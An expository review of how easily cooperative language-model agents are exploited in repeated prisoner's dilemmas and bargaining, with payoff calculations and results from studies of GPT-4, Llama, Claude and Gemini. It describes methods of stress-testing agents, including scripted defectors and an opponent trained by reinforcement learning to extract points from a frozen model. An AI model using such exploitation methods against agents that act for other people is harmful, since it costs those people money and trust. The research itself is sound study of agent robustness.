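# Exploitability of cooperative language model agents in repeated games and negotiations

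## The games, and how a language model is made to play them

Language models are the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People increasingly use them as agents that write messages, buy things and agree terms on their behalf, and these agents will often deal with the same counterpart more than once. Researchers study such dealings with repeated games, in which the players choose, see what the others chose, and choose again. Models usually cooperate at first, and how much the other side can exploit this depends largely on what the model does after the first betrayal.

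Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, gave five models a simple case of this. The model and another agent each pick one of two options without seeing the other's pick. One option is to cooperate and the other is to defect, although the prompt uses neither word. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the previous round the model cooperated and its partner defected, so the model got nothing, and now it has to pick again. Cooperating may encourage the partner to defect again. Defecting guards against that, but it may start a run of rounds worth 1 point each if the partner meant to go back to cooperating.

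### The prisoner's dilemma

The game in this case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the table gives the model's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a standard letter. T (temptation) is the 5 points for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) is the 3 points for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 point for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the 0 points for cooperating with a defector. Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

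The model scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each try to maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and see each other's past moves. Defecting still gives a higher payoff in any single round, but it may lower the player's payoffs in later rounds. Experimenters usually choose payoffs with 2R above T + S (here 6 against 5) so that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The repeated version is as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran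 the first experiment in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

### Why the ending matters

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is an ordinary single game, and both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that cooperating then cannot lead to cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each over the game, but they would have earned 30 each by always cooperating.

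The argument is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions about the players. Defecting in the last round is the better move whatever a player believes about its partner, but every earlier step depends on beliefs about the partner's reasoning and the partner's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a slight chance that the partner will do something other than always defect can make it worthwhile to cooperate for a while. The argument also requires a player to keep expecting defection in the next round even after the partner has cooperated many times in a row. People mostly do not play as the argument predicts. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

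Now suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. (Some papers give the stopping probability, 1 − δ, instead.) The players never know in advance which round will be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) based their account of reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* on this assumption, which they thought the more realistic one.

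A short calculation shows how an uncertain end can support cooperation. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Take a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating with it throughout earns R/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting throughout earns T once and P from then on, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

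which is 1/2 with the payoffs above. At δ = 0.9, a game of ten rounds on average, the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14. At δ = 0.2 the defector comes out ahead, with 5.25 against 3.75.

A partner that punishes defection less severely needs a higher δ to deter it. If the partner only copies the player's last move, the player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. Steady cooperation beats this only when δ is above (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect, however long the game lasts.

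### Six strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Six strategies come up often in work on language models. The table shows what each does over six rounds against an opponent that defects in round two and cooperates in every other round (C for cooperate, D for defect). The players move at the same time, so no strategy can react to the defection before round three.

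| Strategy | Rule | Moves, rounds 1 to 6 | Its points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate every round | C C C C C C | 15 | 20 |
| Always defect | Defect every round | D D D D D D | 26 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | C C D C C C | 17 | 17 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive each defection with probability q (here 1/3) | C C, then C with chance 1/3 or D with chance 2/3, then C C C | 16.3 on average | 18 on average |
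| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for the rest of the game | C C D D D D | 23 | 8 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate first; afterwards repeat the last move if it earned T or R, and switch if it earned P or S | C C D D D D | 23 | 8 |

Always defecting scores highest here only because this opponent never retaliates. Over six rounds against tit-for-tat, it would earn 10 points, while always cooperating would earn 18.

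The last column is more useful for thinking about exploitation. The opponent would have earned 18 points against every strategy except always defect if it had cooperated throughout. Its one defection raises that to 20 against unconditional cooperation, and the cooperator loses 3 points. The same defection lowers the opponent's score by 1 point against tit-for-tat and by 10 against grim trigger. Against generous tit-for-tat the score stays at 18 because of how q is chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets q to the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With these payoffs the first term is smaller, and at that value a lone defection gains the opponent nothing. If a player forgave more often than one time in three, the opponent would gain by defecting.

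Harshness also has a drawback when a defection is a mistake. Suppose two copies of the same strategy play each other and one defects once by accident. Two grim triggers never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tats retaliate in turn indefinitely, one defecting while the other cooperates, and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two generous tit-for-tats do the same until one forgives, which has a one-in-three chance each round. Win-stay-lose-shift looks identical to grim trigger in the table, since exploiting a cooperator counts as winning, but two copies of it recover quickly because after the mistake they both defect once, do badly, and switch back to cooperating.

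*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a computer tournament with games of 200 rounds, in which tit-for-tat scored the most points against 13 other invited programs and a random player. Tit-for-tat won again in a second tournament, which had 62 entries and games of uncertain length. These victories depended a good deal on the format, though. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reworked the first tournament's scores as a two-stage contest, covering every possible division of the programs into three groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, while the most successful program won 30%.

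### Groups and prices

The public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. In the standard linear version, m is between 1 and n, so each point contributed returns more than one point to the group as a whole but less than one to the contributor.

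In a simple example, four players have 10 points each, and each player puts all or none of them into the pot. The multiplier is 2, so every point in the pot gives each player half a point.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

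A free rider is a member who takes the benefit and contributes little or nothing. Anyone who switches from contributing to free riding gains 5 points, and each of the others loses 5, however many others contribute. Retaliation is also harder to target than it is between two players, because a contributor who responds to a free rider by withholding hurts the other contributors just as much. A group with one free rider can therefore end up in the bottom row even though nobody wanted that.

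Bargaining over a price is different because the players aren't limited to two fixed moves. Suppose a seller would rather keep a bicycle than take less than $60 for it, and a buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $100. These are their reservation prices, and each side normally knows only its own. The $40 between them is the surplus. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal, and the price determines how they split the surplus. At $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10. If the talks fail, neither gains anything. If the seller's reservation price were above the buyer's, there would be no surplus, and any deal would leave at least one of them worse off than walking away.

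In bargaining, the closest equivalents to cooperating are making concessions and being candid about one's limit, and a counterpart can exploit either. A buyer who learns that the seller will take $60 has little reason to offer $75. Much of what the two say is cheap talk, messages that are free to send and bind nobody, such as a buyer's claim to have only $65. Backward induction also applies to bargaining. If the buyer can make one final take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller who cares only about the money should accept $61, and a buyer who expects this can safely refuse every earlier offer.

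### From payoff table to prompt

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. To make one play a game, researchers write a small program that runs the match. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) use a program that turns the payoff table into a few sentences of rules, with the letters F and J as neutral names for the two moves, and prompts the model to choose one. The program accepts a single token (the unit of text a model produces, here one letter) as the answer. It then works out the points, adds the result to a written history, and sends the rules and history back to the model for the next round, for ten rounds in all. When two models play each other, each gets its own prompt, which doesn't include the other's current choice, so the moves are in effect simultaneous. The opponent can also be a few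 lines of code. One such opponent in the paper defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round, much like the opponent in the table of strategies.

In this set-up the model usually carries nothing from one round to the next, so it knows only as much of the partner's past play as the experimenter includes in the prompt. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran games of 100 rounds and tried showing the models only the most recent rounds. To check whether the models could read the prompt, they asked during play for the lowest possible payoff, the move a player had made in a given round, and the running totals. The models answered most questions correctly between 80% and 100% of the time. With an earlier prompt, the models had to add up the totals themselves, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did much worse on those questions until the prompt supplied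 the sums.

Other choices vary from study to study. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tell the model that it is playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and call the moves by their usual names, so the model may well draw on what it learned from decades of writing about that game. In one condition, the game has a known length of 50 rounds. In another, it has a 5% chance of stopping after each round, so δ is 0.95 and a game lasts 20 rounds on average. The model's replies are also partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Akata and colleagues set it to zero, while Fontana and colleagues left it at 0.7 and averaged the results of 100 repetitions of each game.

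Pal and colleagues mostly describe a single previous round, as in the case at the start, rather than running a full game, and ask the model for its next move 50 times. They do this for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and separately for the opening move. The five resulting frequencies of cooperation make up a memory-one strategy. Tit-for-tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), where the first number is for the opening move and the rest are for the moves after mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting, and mutual defection, in that order. From these five numbers one can calculate how the strategy would fare against any opponent, including ones nobody has tried. The calculation assumes that a model shown a single round acts like the same model shown a long history, which may not be true.

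Language models usually have nothing at stake in these games. Participants in economics experiments typically take home money that depends on their score, but a model's points are numbers in a text, and losing them has no effect on it. Its training and the prompt take the place of a motive. Fontana and colleagues tell the model to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run", while Pal and colleagues say only, in their basic prompt, that the final reward is the total number of points. The arguments for defecting all depend on the player wanting points. When a model cooperates in a round it knows is the last, it may have missed the opportunity to gain by defecting, or it may not be trying to maximise points, and the move alone doesn't show which.

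## What counts as exploitation, and how it is measured

Many studies report how often a model cooperates. This rate is 100% both when a model and its partner cooperate in every round and when the model keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. The two cases differ in the points each player earns. The opponent's gain is what it earns above the payoff from mutual cooperation. The model's loss is the difference between what it could have secured by defecting in every round and what it earned.

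### A worked example

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and a continuation probability δ of 0.8. Such a game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate expect 150 points each. A player who always defects can expect at least 85 points (five rounds at 17), whatever the other player does.

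Suppose the opponent defects in every round.

| Model's strategy | Opponent earns | Opponent's gain over 150 | Model earns | Model's loss against 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 185 | +35 | 0 | 85 |
| Tit-for-tat | 105 | −45 | 68 | 17 |
| Always defect | 85 | −65 | 85 | 0 |

The unconditional cooperator gives up 17 points a round and gets nothing back. Tit-for-tat gives up those points only in the first round. After that both players defect, and each earns 68 points in total over the expected four remaining rounds. The opponent would have done better by cooperating with tit-for-tat throughout, so the most any opponent can gain by exploiting tit-for-tat in this game is zero.

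No strategy could score more than 85 against this opponent. Measuring the loss from 85, instead of from the 150 points for mutual cooperation, avoids penalizing the model because its partner was never going to cooperate. Tit-for-tat finishes 82 points below mutual cooperation here, but only the 17 points it lost in the opening round were avoidable.

Tit-for-tat also finishes 37 points behind its opponent, but whether that counts as exploitation depends on the standard used. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals*, distinguish two. A competitive strategy never earns less than its opponent. A partner strategy never defects first, and if it averages less than R per round, so does its opponent. They prove that whenever δ is below 1, a competitive strategy can never be the first to cooperate. Requiring a model never to be behind therefore rules out opening with cooperation,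 and two such models will defect against each other for the whole game. The partner standard is more useful for a cooperative agent because it allows the model to take a small loss as long as the opponent doesn't profit from causing it.

"Exploitability" has a narrower meaning in research on two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. It is how much less a strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it than perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is highly exploitable, while choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability is not exploitable. One number is enough in these games because the opponent that gains the most also does the most damage.

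In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent that hurts a model most can be different from the one that scores highest itself. A constant defector hurts tit-for-tat most, lowering the model's score by 17 points and its own by 45. Applied unchanged, the zero-sum measure would give always defecting a perfect score and tit-for-tat a worse one, and it would ignore the 45 points that a constant defector forgoes against tit-for-tat. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define in games that aren't zero-sum, and test their models against particular opponents instead.

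### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat lies between the first two rows of the table. It is identical to tit-for-tat when q, its chance of forgiving, is 0, and to unconditional cooperation when q is 1. Above some value of q in between, always defecting against it becomes more profitable than cooperating with it.

An opponent that always defects earns T in the first round. In each later round it earns T if the model forgives and P if it doesn't, which averages P + q(T − P). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the opponent's total is

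T + δ[P + q(T − P)]/(1 − δ).

Mutual cooperation would have given it R/(1 − δ). Always defecting pays more when

q > [R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(T − P)].

With the payoffs above, the opponent's total is 105 + 80q. That passes 150 when q exceeds 9/16, or about 0.56.

The opponent could also defect once and then return to cooperation. It gains 7 points immediately, but loses 30 in the next round if the game continues and the model retaliates, which happens with probability 0.8(1 − q). A single defection therefore raises its expected score only if q is above 17/24, or about 0.71, so the lower limit of 9/16 is the one that matters here. Hilbe and colleagues show that checking two opponents is enough for any strategy that depends only on the previous round and never defects first. Such a strategy is a partner strategy if it prevents both from profiting: one that always defects, and one that defects,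 restores cooperation and then defects again.

The published formula for q, introduced earlier with the six strategies, applies to endless games in which later rounds count as much as early ones. With these payoffs it gives (R − P)/(T − P), or 0.65, which is too high a limit for a game that may stop after any round. A model with q = 0.6 would be safe according to the formula, but at δ = 0.8 a constant defector would earn 153 points against it, while the model would earn 27. The formula's limit is too high because retaliation comes a round late, and one time in five there is no next round. The correct limit falls as games get shorter and reaches zero at δ = 0.35, where even grim trigger only just deters defection.

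The payoffs can also change which kind of defection sets the limit. With the more common values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, lone defections become profitable first, so the limit is 1 − (T − R)/[δ(R − S)], which is one in three for an endless game and one in six at δ = 0.8.

Pal and colleagues found a language model close to this limit. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 these common payoffs and a prompt that didn't mention a stopping probability, and it cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after its partner had exploited it. They then calculated how this strategy would do in games of different lengths. At δ = 0.9, no opponent could get more from it than mutual cooperation pays, but at δ = 0.8, all of a million randomly generated opponents did. (When the prompt stated the stopping probability, Llama switched to grim trigger or something very close to it.) The same forgiving behavior can therefore be safe or exploitable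 depending on δ, which the model may not know.

Staying under the limit removes the incentive to exploit the model, but it doesn't protect the model from an opponent that defects anyway. At q = 1/2 in the worked example, a constant defector earns 145 points, less than it would have earned by cooperating, but the model still gets only 34, a loss of 51.

Above the limit, the 85-point baseline can understate the model's loss. At q = 3/4, a constant defector earns 165 points and the model earns 17, which is 68 below the baseline. But an opponent that maximized its own points would have cooperated with a model that forgave half the time, and that model would have earned 150. Compared with that score, the model lost 133 points by forgiving more often.

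### What too little forgiveness costs

The safest way to avoid being exploited is never to forgive. Hilbe and colleagues prove that if any strategy that remembers only one round can deter exploitation in a given game, grim trigger can too. But never forgiving works badly when someone defects by mistake. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) shows that even arbitrarily low error rates drastically worsen tit-for-tat's results, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this without exposing the player to exploitation.

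The next table shows both losses for the worked example. The middle column covers two copies of a strategy playing each other when one defects by accident in the first round. Without the mistake, they would have earned 300 points between them. The right-hand column gives the earnings of an opponent that always defects, which breaks even at 150 points.

| Strategy | Joint points of two copies after one mistake | Constant defector's points |
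|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 175 | 105 |
| Tit-for-tat | 185 | 105 |
| Forgiver | 185 | 141 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 256 | 141 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/2 | 262 | 145 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 277 | 185 |

Two grim trigger players lose over 40% of their joint points after a single accidental defection, because both defect from the third round onwards. Two tit-for-tat players do little better with these payoffs, because they take turns defecting, which yields 18.5 points per player per round, compared with 17 for mutual defection. Generous tit-for-tat recovers most of the lost value and still gives a selfish opponent no reason to defect.

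The strategy Forgiver defects once after the other player exploits it and otherwise cooperates. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable despite mistakes and exploitation, but in a game where players move in turns. When both players move at once, as in most experiments with language models, two Forgivers respond to a mistake by taking turns punishing each other, just as two tit-for-tat players do. A strategy's name, or its reputation in one version of the game, is therefore a poor guide to how it handles errors in another.

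### Why cooperation between copies reveals little

In self-play, a model plays a copy of itself. None of the strategies in the last table is ever the first to defect, so without mistakes they all cooperate in every round of self-play and earn 150 points. But a constant defector would earn from 105 to 185 points against them, depending on the strategy, so a perfect self-play record doesn't show how exploitable a strategy is.

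The same goes for cross-play, in which different models play each other, if all of them open by cooperating. Pal and colleagues ran all 15 pairings of five models, including each model with itself, and told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, even though their memory-one strategies clearly differed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o played grim trigger, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver.

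Claude's strategy also did best in tournaments between the five models' strategies, coming first in 12 of 15, but an opponent can exploit it in any game that might end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an average length of 100 rounds, a constant defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, for a total of about 301, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. Claude's strategy gets about 50, half of what it could have secured by always defecting. A study that reported only the opponent's gain of about 1 point would miss most of the harm to the model.

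This calculation assumes that the prompt describes only one previous round. When it described the last two, Claude defected twice after each time it was exploited, which lowers a constant defector's average in a long game to 2.33 points a round. Pal and colleagues classed Claude's two-round strategy as a partner. By contrast, Llama and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had partner strategies for an endless game when the prompt described one round, but not when it described two. Estimates of exploitability are therefore specific to the combination of model and prompt.

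Piche and colleagues found a similar gap between self-play and exposure to selfish agents in a game with conversation. Two agents exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are usually worth more to one of them than to the other. The researchers trained some agents to maximize the pair's combined reward and others to maximize only their own. Two cooperative agents averaged 49.9 points each per round, and two selfish agents averaged 27.5 each. When a cooperative agent met a selfish one, the selfish agent averaged 50.6 and the cooperative one 17.5. Against a cooperative partner, the selfish agent thus earned less than a point more than a cooperative agent did. Against a selfish partner, the cooperative agent earned 10 points less than a selfish agent did.

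### Choosing an opponent for the test

The simplest alternative to using another model as the opponent is a script that follows a fixed rule. A script takes little compute and is repeatable, but many scripts fail to separate important strategies. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all respond identically to an opponent that always cooperates, because all three keep cooperating if the opponent never defects. An opponent that always defects exposes the unconditional cooperator, but it doesn't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the game. Separating those two requires a script that defects and then returns to cooperation, like the one-time defector that Akata and colleagues used. This script shows whether the model forgives a defection, but not how much an opponent could gain by exploiting that forgiveness, because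 it defects only once.

Constant defection isn't always the most profitable strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested people against extortionate programs, which reward cooperation but keep the larger share. More than half of these programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have paid.

One kind of random opponent, used by Fontana and colleagues, cooperates with a fixed probability p in every round, whatever the model does. It is reasonable for testing how a model's behavior varies with the amount of defection it faces. It can't show whether forgiveness gets exploited, because it defects just as often against a model that always retaliates as against one that never does. In the worked example, each cooperative move against this opponent earns the model 17 − 10p fewer points than defecting would, or 12 fewer at p = 1/2, whether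 or not the opponent has just defected. Neither retaliation nor reconciliation changes the opponent's behavior, so the highest-scoring policy is to defect every time. A low score therefore shows that the model cooperated with an opponent that wasn't responding to it, which is a real weakness but a different one from being exploited for forgiving.

The million random opponents in Pal and colleagues' calculations respond to the previous round. Each has randomly drawn chances of cooperating after each possible outcome, so some happen to take advantage of a forgiving model. Pal and colleagues report the share of opponents that earn more against a model's strategy than the strategy earns against a copy of itself. For Claude's strategy, this was 2% when games averaged 100 rounds and 50% when they averaged five. The share measures how likely a random opponent is to profit, not how much it gains.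 An opponent that always defects gains about one point over the whole game at both lengths, which is a larger fraction of the total in the shorter game. A strategy with a low share isn't necessarily safe, because a deliberate opponent would not choose its moves at random.

Cross-play is closer to how agents will meet in practice, and it can reveal opportunities for exploitation that play against a script would not. When Pal and colleagues told the models that there would be exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the last. Against each of the other four models, this earned it 32 points instead of 30 and left its partner with 27. But the results depend on which models take part and what they have been told to do. When a sentence was added telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected always or nearly always. Good results among models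 with neutral instructions are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave if its owner has given it an instruction like that.

Human opponents can notice patterns, change their plans and, if the experimenter pays them by their score, benefit from exploiting the model. But if most of them choose to cooperate, the data will contain few attempts at exploitation. When Anwar and Georgalos estimated their participants' strategies, there was so much cooperation that they could not cleanly separate people who would always cooperate from people who would have retaliated. It is similarly hard to judge a model from games in which nobody tries to exploit it.

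The most direct approach is to freeze the model, so that it can't adapt, and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent to earn as much as possible from it. Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the opponent's reward rose while the model's fell. This method comes closest to measuring what the best available opponent could gain, and researchers don't have to guess the model's weakness in advance. The result is only a lower bound, though. If the opponent finds no weakness, a longer training run or a different learner might still find one.

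## How models respond after a partner defects

Two early studies gave opposite impressions of how language models respond when a partner defects. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did and quickly forgave a partner that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. These models are several generations old, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the two findings side by side.

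### GPT-4 and the one-time defector

Akata and colleagues told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and used payoffs of T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. Five models played one another and three scripts: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The table shows how many times each model defected against each script, and how many points two of the scripts scored. If both players cooperated in every round, each would score 80 points.

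| Model | Defections against constant cooperator | Against one-time defector | Against constant defector | One-time defector's points | Constant defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 55 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 60 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 74 | 80 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine against the one-time defector, which kept cooperating and scored nothing in those nine rounds. This makes GPT-4 very hard to exploit. A constant defector earns 25 points less than it would have by cooperating, while GPT-4 loses only 5 points. By contrast, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 (an older OpenAI model) never defected against anyone, so the constant defector gained 20 points over mutual cooperation while they lost the 50 points they could have secured.

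GPT-4's permanent defection may not have been a mistake. The one-time defector cooperates from round two onwards whatever its partner does, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting permanently, compared with the 74 it would have earned from tit-for-tat and 72 from unconditional cooperation. But if GPT-4 had been maximizing its points, it should also have defected against the constant cooperator, at least in the last round, and it never did. Its defections look more like a reaction to the partner's defection than an attempt to maximize points.

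Akata and colleagues tested how robust the result was by changing the order and names of the options, replacing points with dollars or coins, and adding cover stories. Joint cooperation with the one-time defector stayed at or below 10% of rounds in all but two combinations of labels and units, both using coins. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first. In the 2023 version of the study, GPT-4 did forgive when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It retaliated once and went back to cooperating in round three.

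GPT-4 did not adjust to changes in the probability that the game would continue, which, as Anwar and Georgalos point out, is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. Pal and colleagues report that GPT-4 defected in every round if it was told of any chance, however small, that the game would stop. Its unforgiving play was therefore not a reasoned response to a short game.

### Random partners over a hundred rounds

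Fontana and colleagues told each model that the game would last 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model's opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1 across games. They recorded how often each model cooperated and gave it a forgiveness score, which compared the defections it forgave with the times it kept defecting after the opponent had started cooperating again.

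Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time. Its cooperation then rose steeply, reaching the midpoint of the rise when opponents cooperated 60% to 70% of the time. When opponents cooperated more than 70% of the time, its play was closest to unconditional cooperation. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and fell short of full cooperation even with one that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated in nearly all rounds with an opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent. Grim trigger described Llama 3's play better than any other standard strategy against every opponent.

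Forgiving these opponents lowered Llama 2's score. Against an opponent that defects in 30% of rounds, a player that always cooperates averages 2.1 points a round, while one that always defects averages 3.8. The opponent averages 3.6 against the cooperator, more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Over 100 rounds, the opponent gains 60 points compared with mutual cooperation, and the cooperator loses 170 compared with always defecting, although the opponent isn't trying to take advantage of anyone.

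Llama 2 did worse still in a preliminary test against a constant defector. With the whole history in its prompt, it began defecting consistently after five to ten rounds, but then drifted back and cooperated fully from about round 50. A constant defector would earn about 250 points from the second half of such a game alone. Even if Llama 2 had defected throughout the first half, its opponent's total would reach 300, the same as each player would earn from mutual cooperation over the whole game. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues chose this ten-round window for their main experiments because constant defection is the only sensible reply to such an opponent. Their main results therefore come from a setting that suppresses Llama 2's most exploitable behavior.

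The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Llama 2, the only model in both, was very tolerant of a mostly cooperative partner each time. Llama 3 behaved much like GPT-4. The results don't support a general claim that language models are forgiving or unforgiving. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites both studies for the claim that trust is hard to restore with a model after a betrayal. That is true of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but not of Llama 2 when its partner mostly cooperates.

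### Seven tournaments

A model can forgive its partner by returning to cooperation right after being exploited, or after a round in which both defected. Neither study separates these two cases, but Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, recorded them separately in tournaments that produced nearly 32,000 decisions by models.

The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The prompt included this probability, up to 20 past moves, and instructions to maximize total score and give a short explanation before the move. The first six tournaments each started with two copies of each of twelve players. Ten were classic programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player, and the other two were models from OpenAI and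 Google. Two of these tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the other four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped all the classic programs except the random player and a "Bayesian" one. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays the best reply.

The next table gives the probability that a model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. "Noisy" is a tournament in which Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting the random player back in, and "models" is the seventh tournament. Both had a 10% ending probability.

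| Model and tournament | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 100% | 19% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, noisy | 99% | 23% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, models | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
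| Gemini 2.5 Flash, noisy | 99% | 11% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, models | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, models | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

All three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, so they differed only in how they responded after a defection. Gemini seldom forgave a partner's defection, GPT-4o mini forgave more often, and Claude forgave most of the time. Claude was also the most likely to return to cooperation after its own successful defection. GPT-4o mini returned to cooperation in that situation about a third of the time in the same tournament.

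These rates depend on the tournament as well as the model. GPT-4o mini forgave 16% of the time in one tournament and 47% in another that had the same payoffs and ending probability but different opponents. Gemini's rate more than tripled when the random player kept returning. When matches were likely to be shorter, Gemini forgave slightly less, as it should in theory, while GPT-4o mini forgave slightly more.

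### Who won

After each of the first four phases, the number of copies of each player changed according to how its average score per move compared with the others'. The table shows the populations in the fifth and last phase.

| Tournament | Most numerous players | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | Win-stay-lose-shift 6, grim trigger 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | Tit-for-tat 3 | 2 | 2 |
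| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Newer models, 25% | No change | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 16, suspicious tit-for-tat 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Newer models, noisy | Bayesian 4, generous tit-for-tat 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Models (4 copies each at the start) | Bayesian 6, Gemini 6 | 3 | 6 |

Claude finished the seventh tournament with 5 copies, two more than GPT-4o mini, despite forgiving more. That difference is weak evidence because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Their formula also multiplies a player's copies by the square of its relative score and rounds to a whole number, so a player with two copies must score about 12% above average to gain a third. The complete stability at 25% may be partly due to this rounding.

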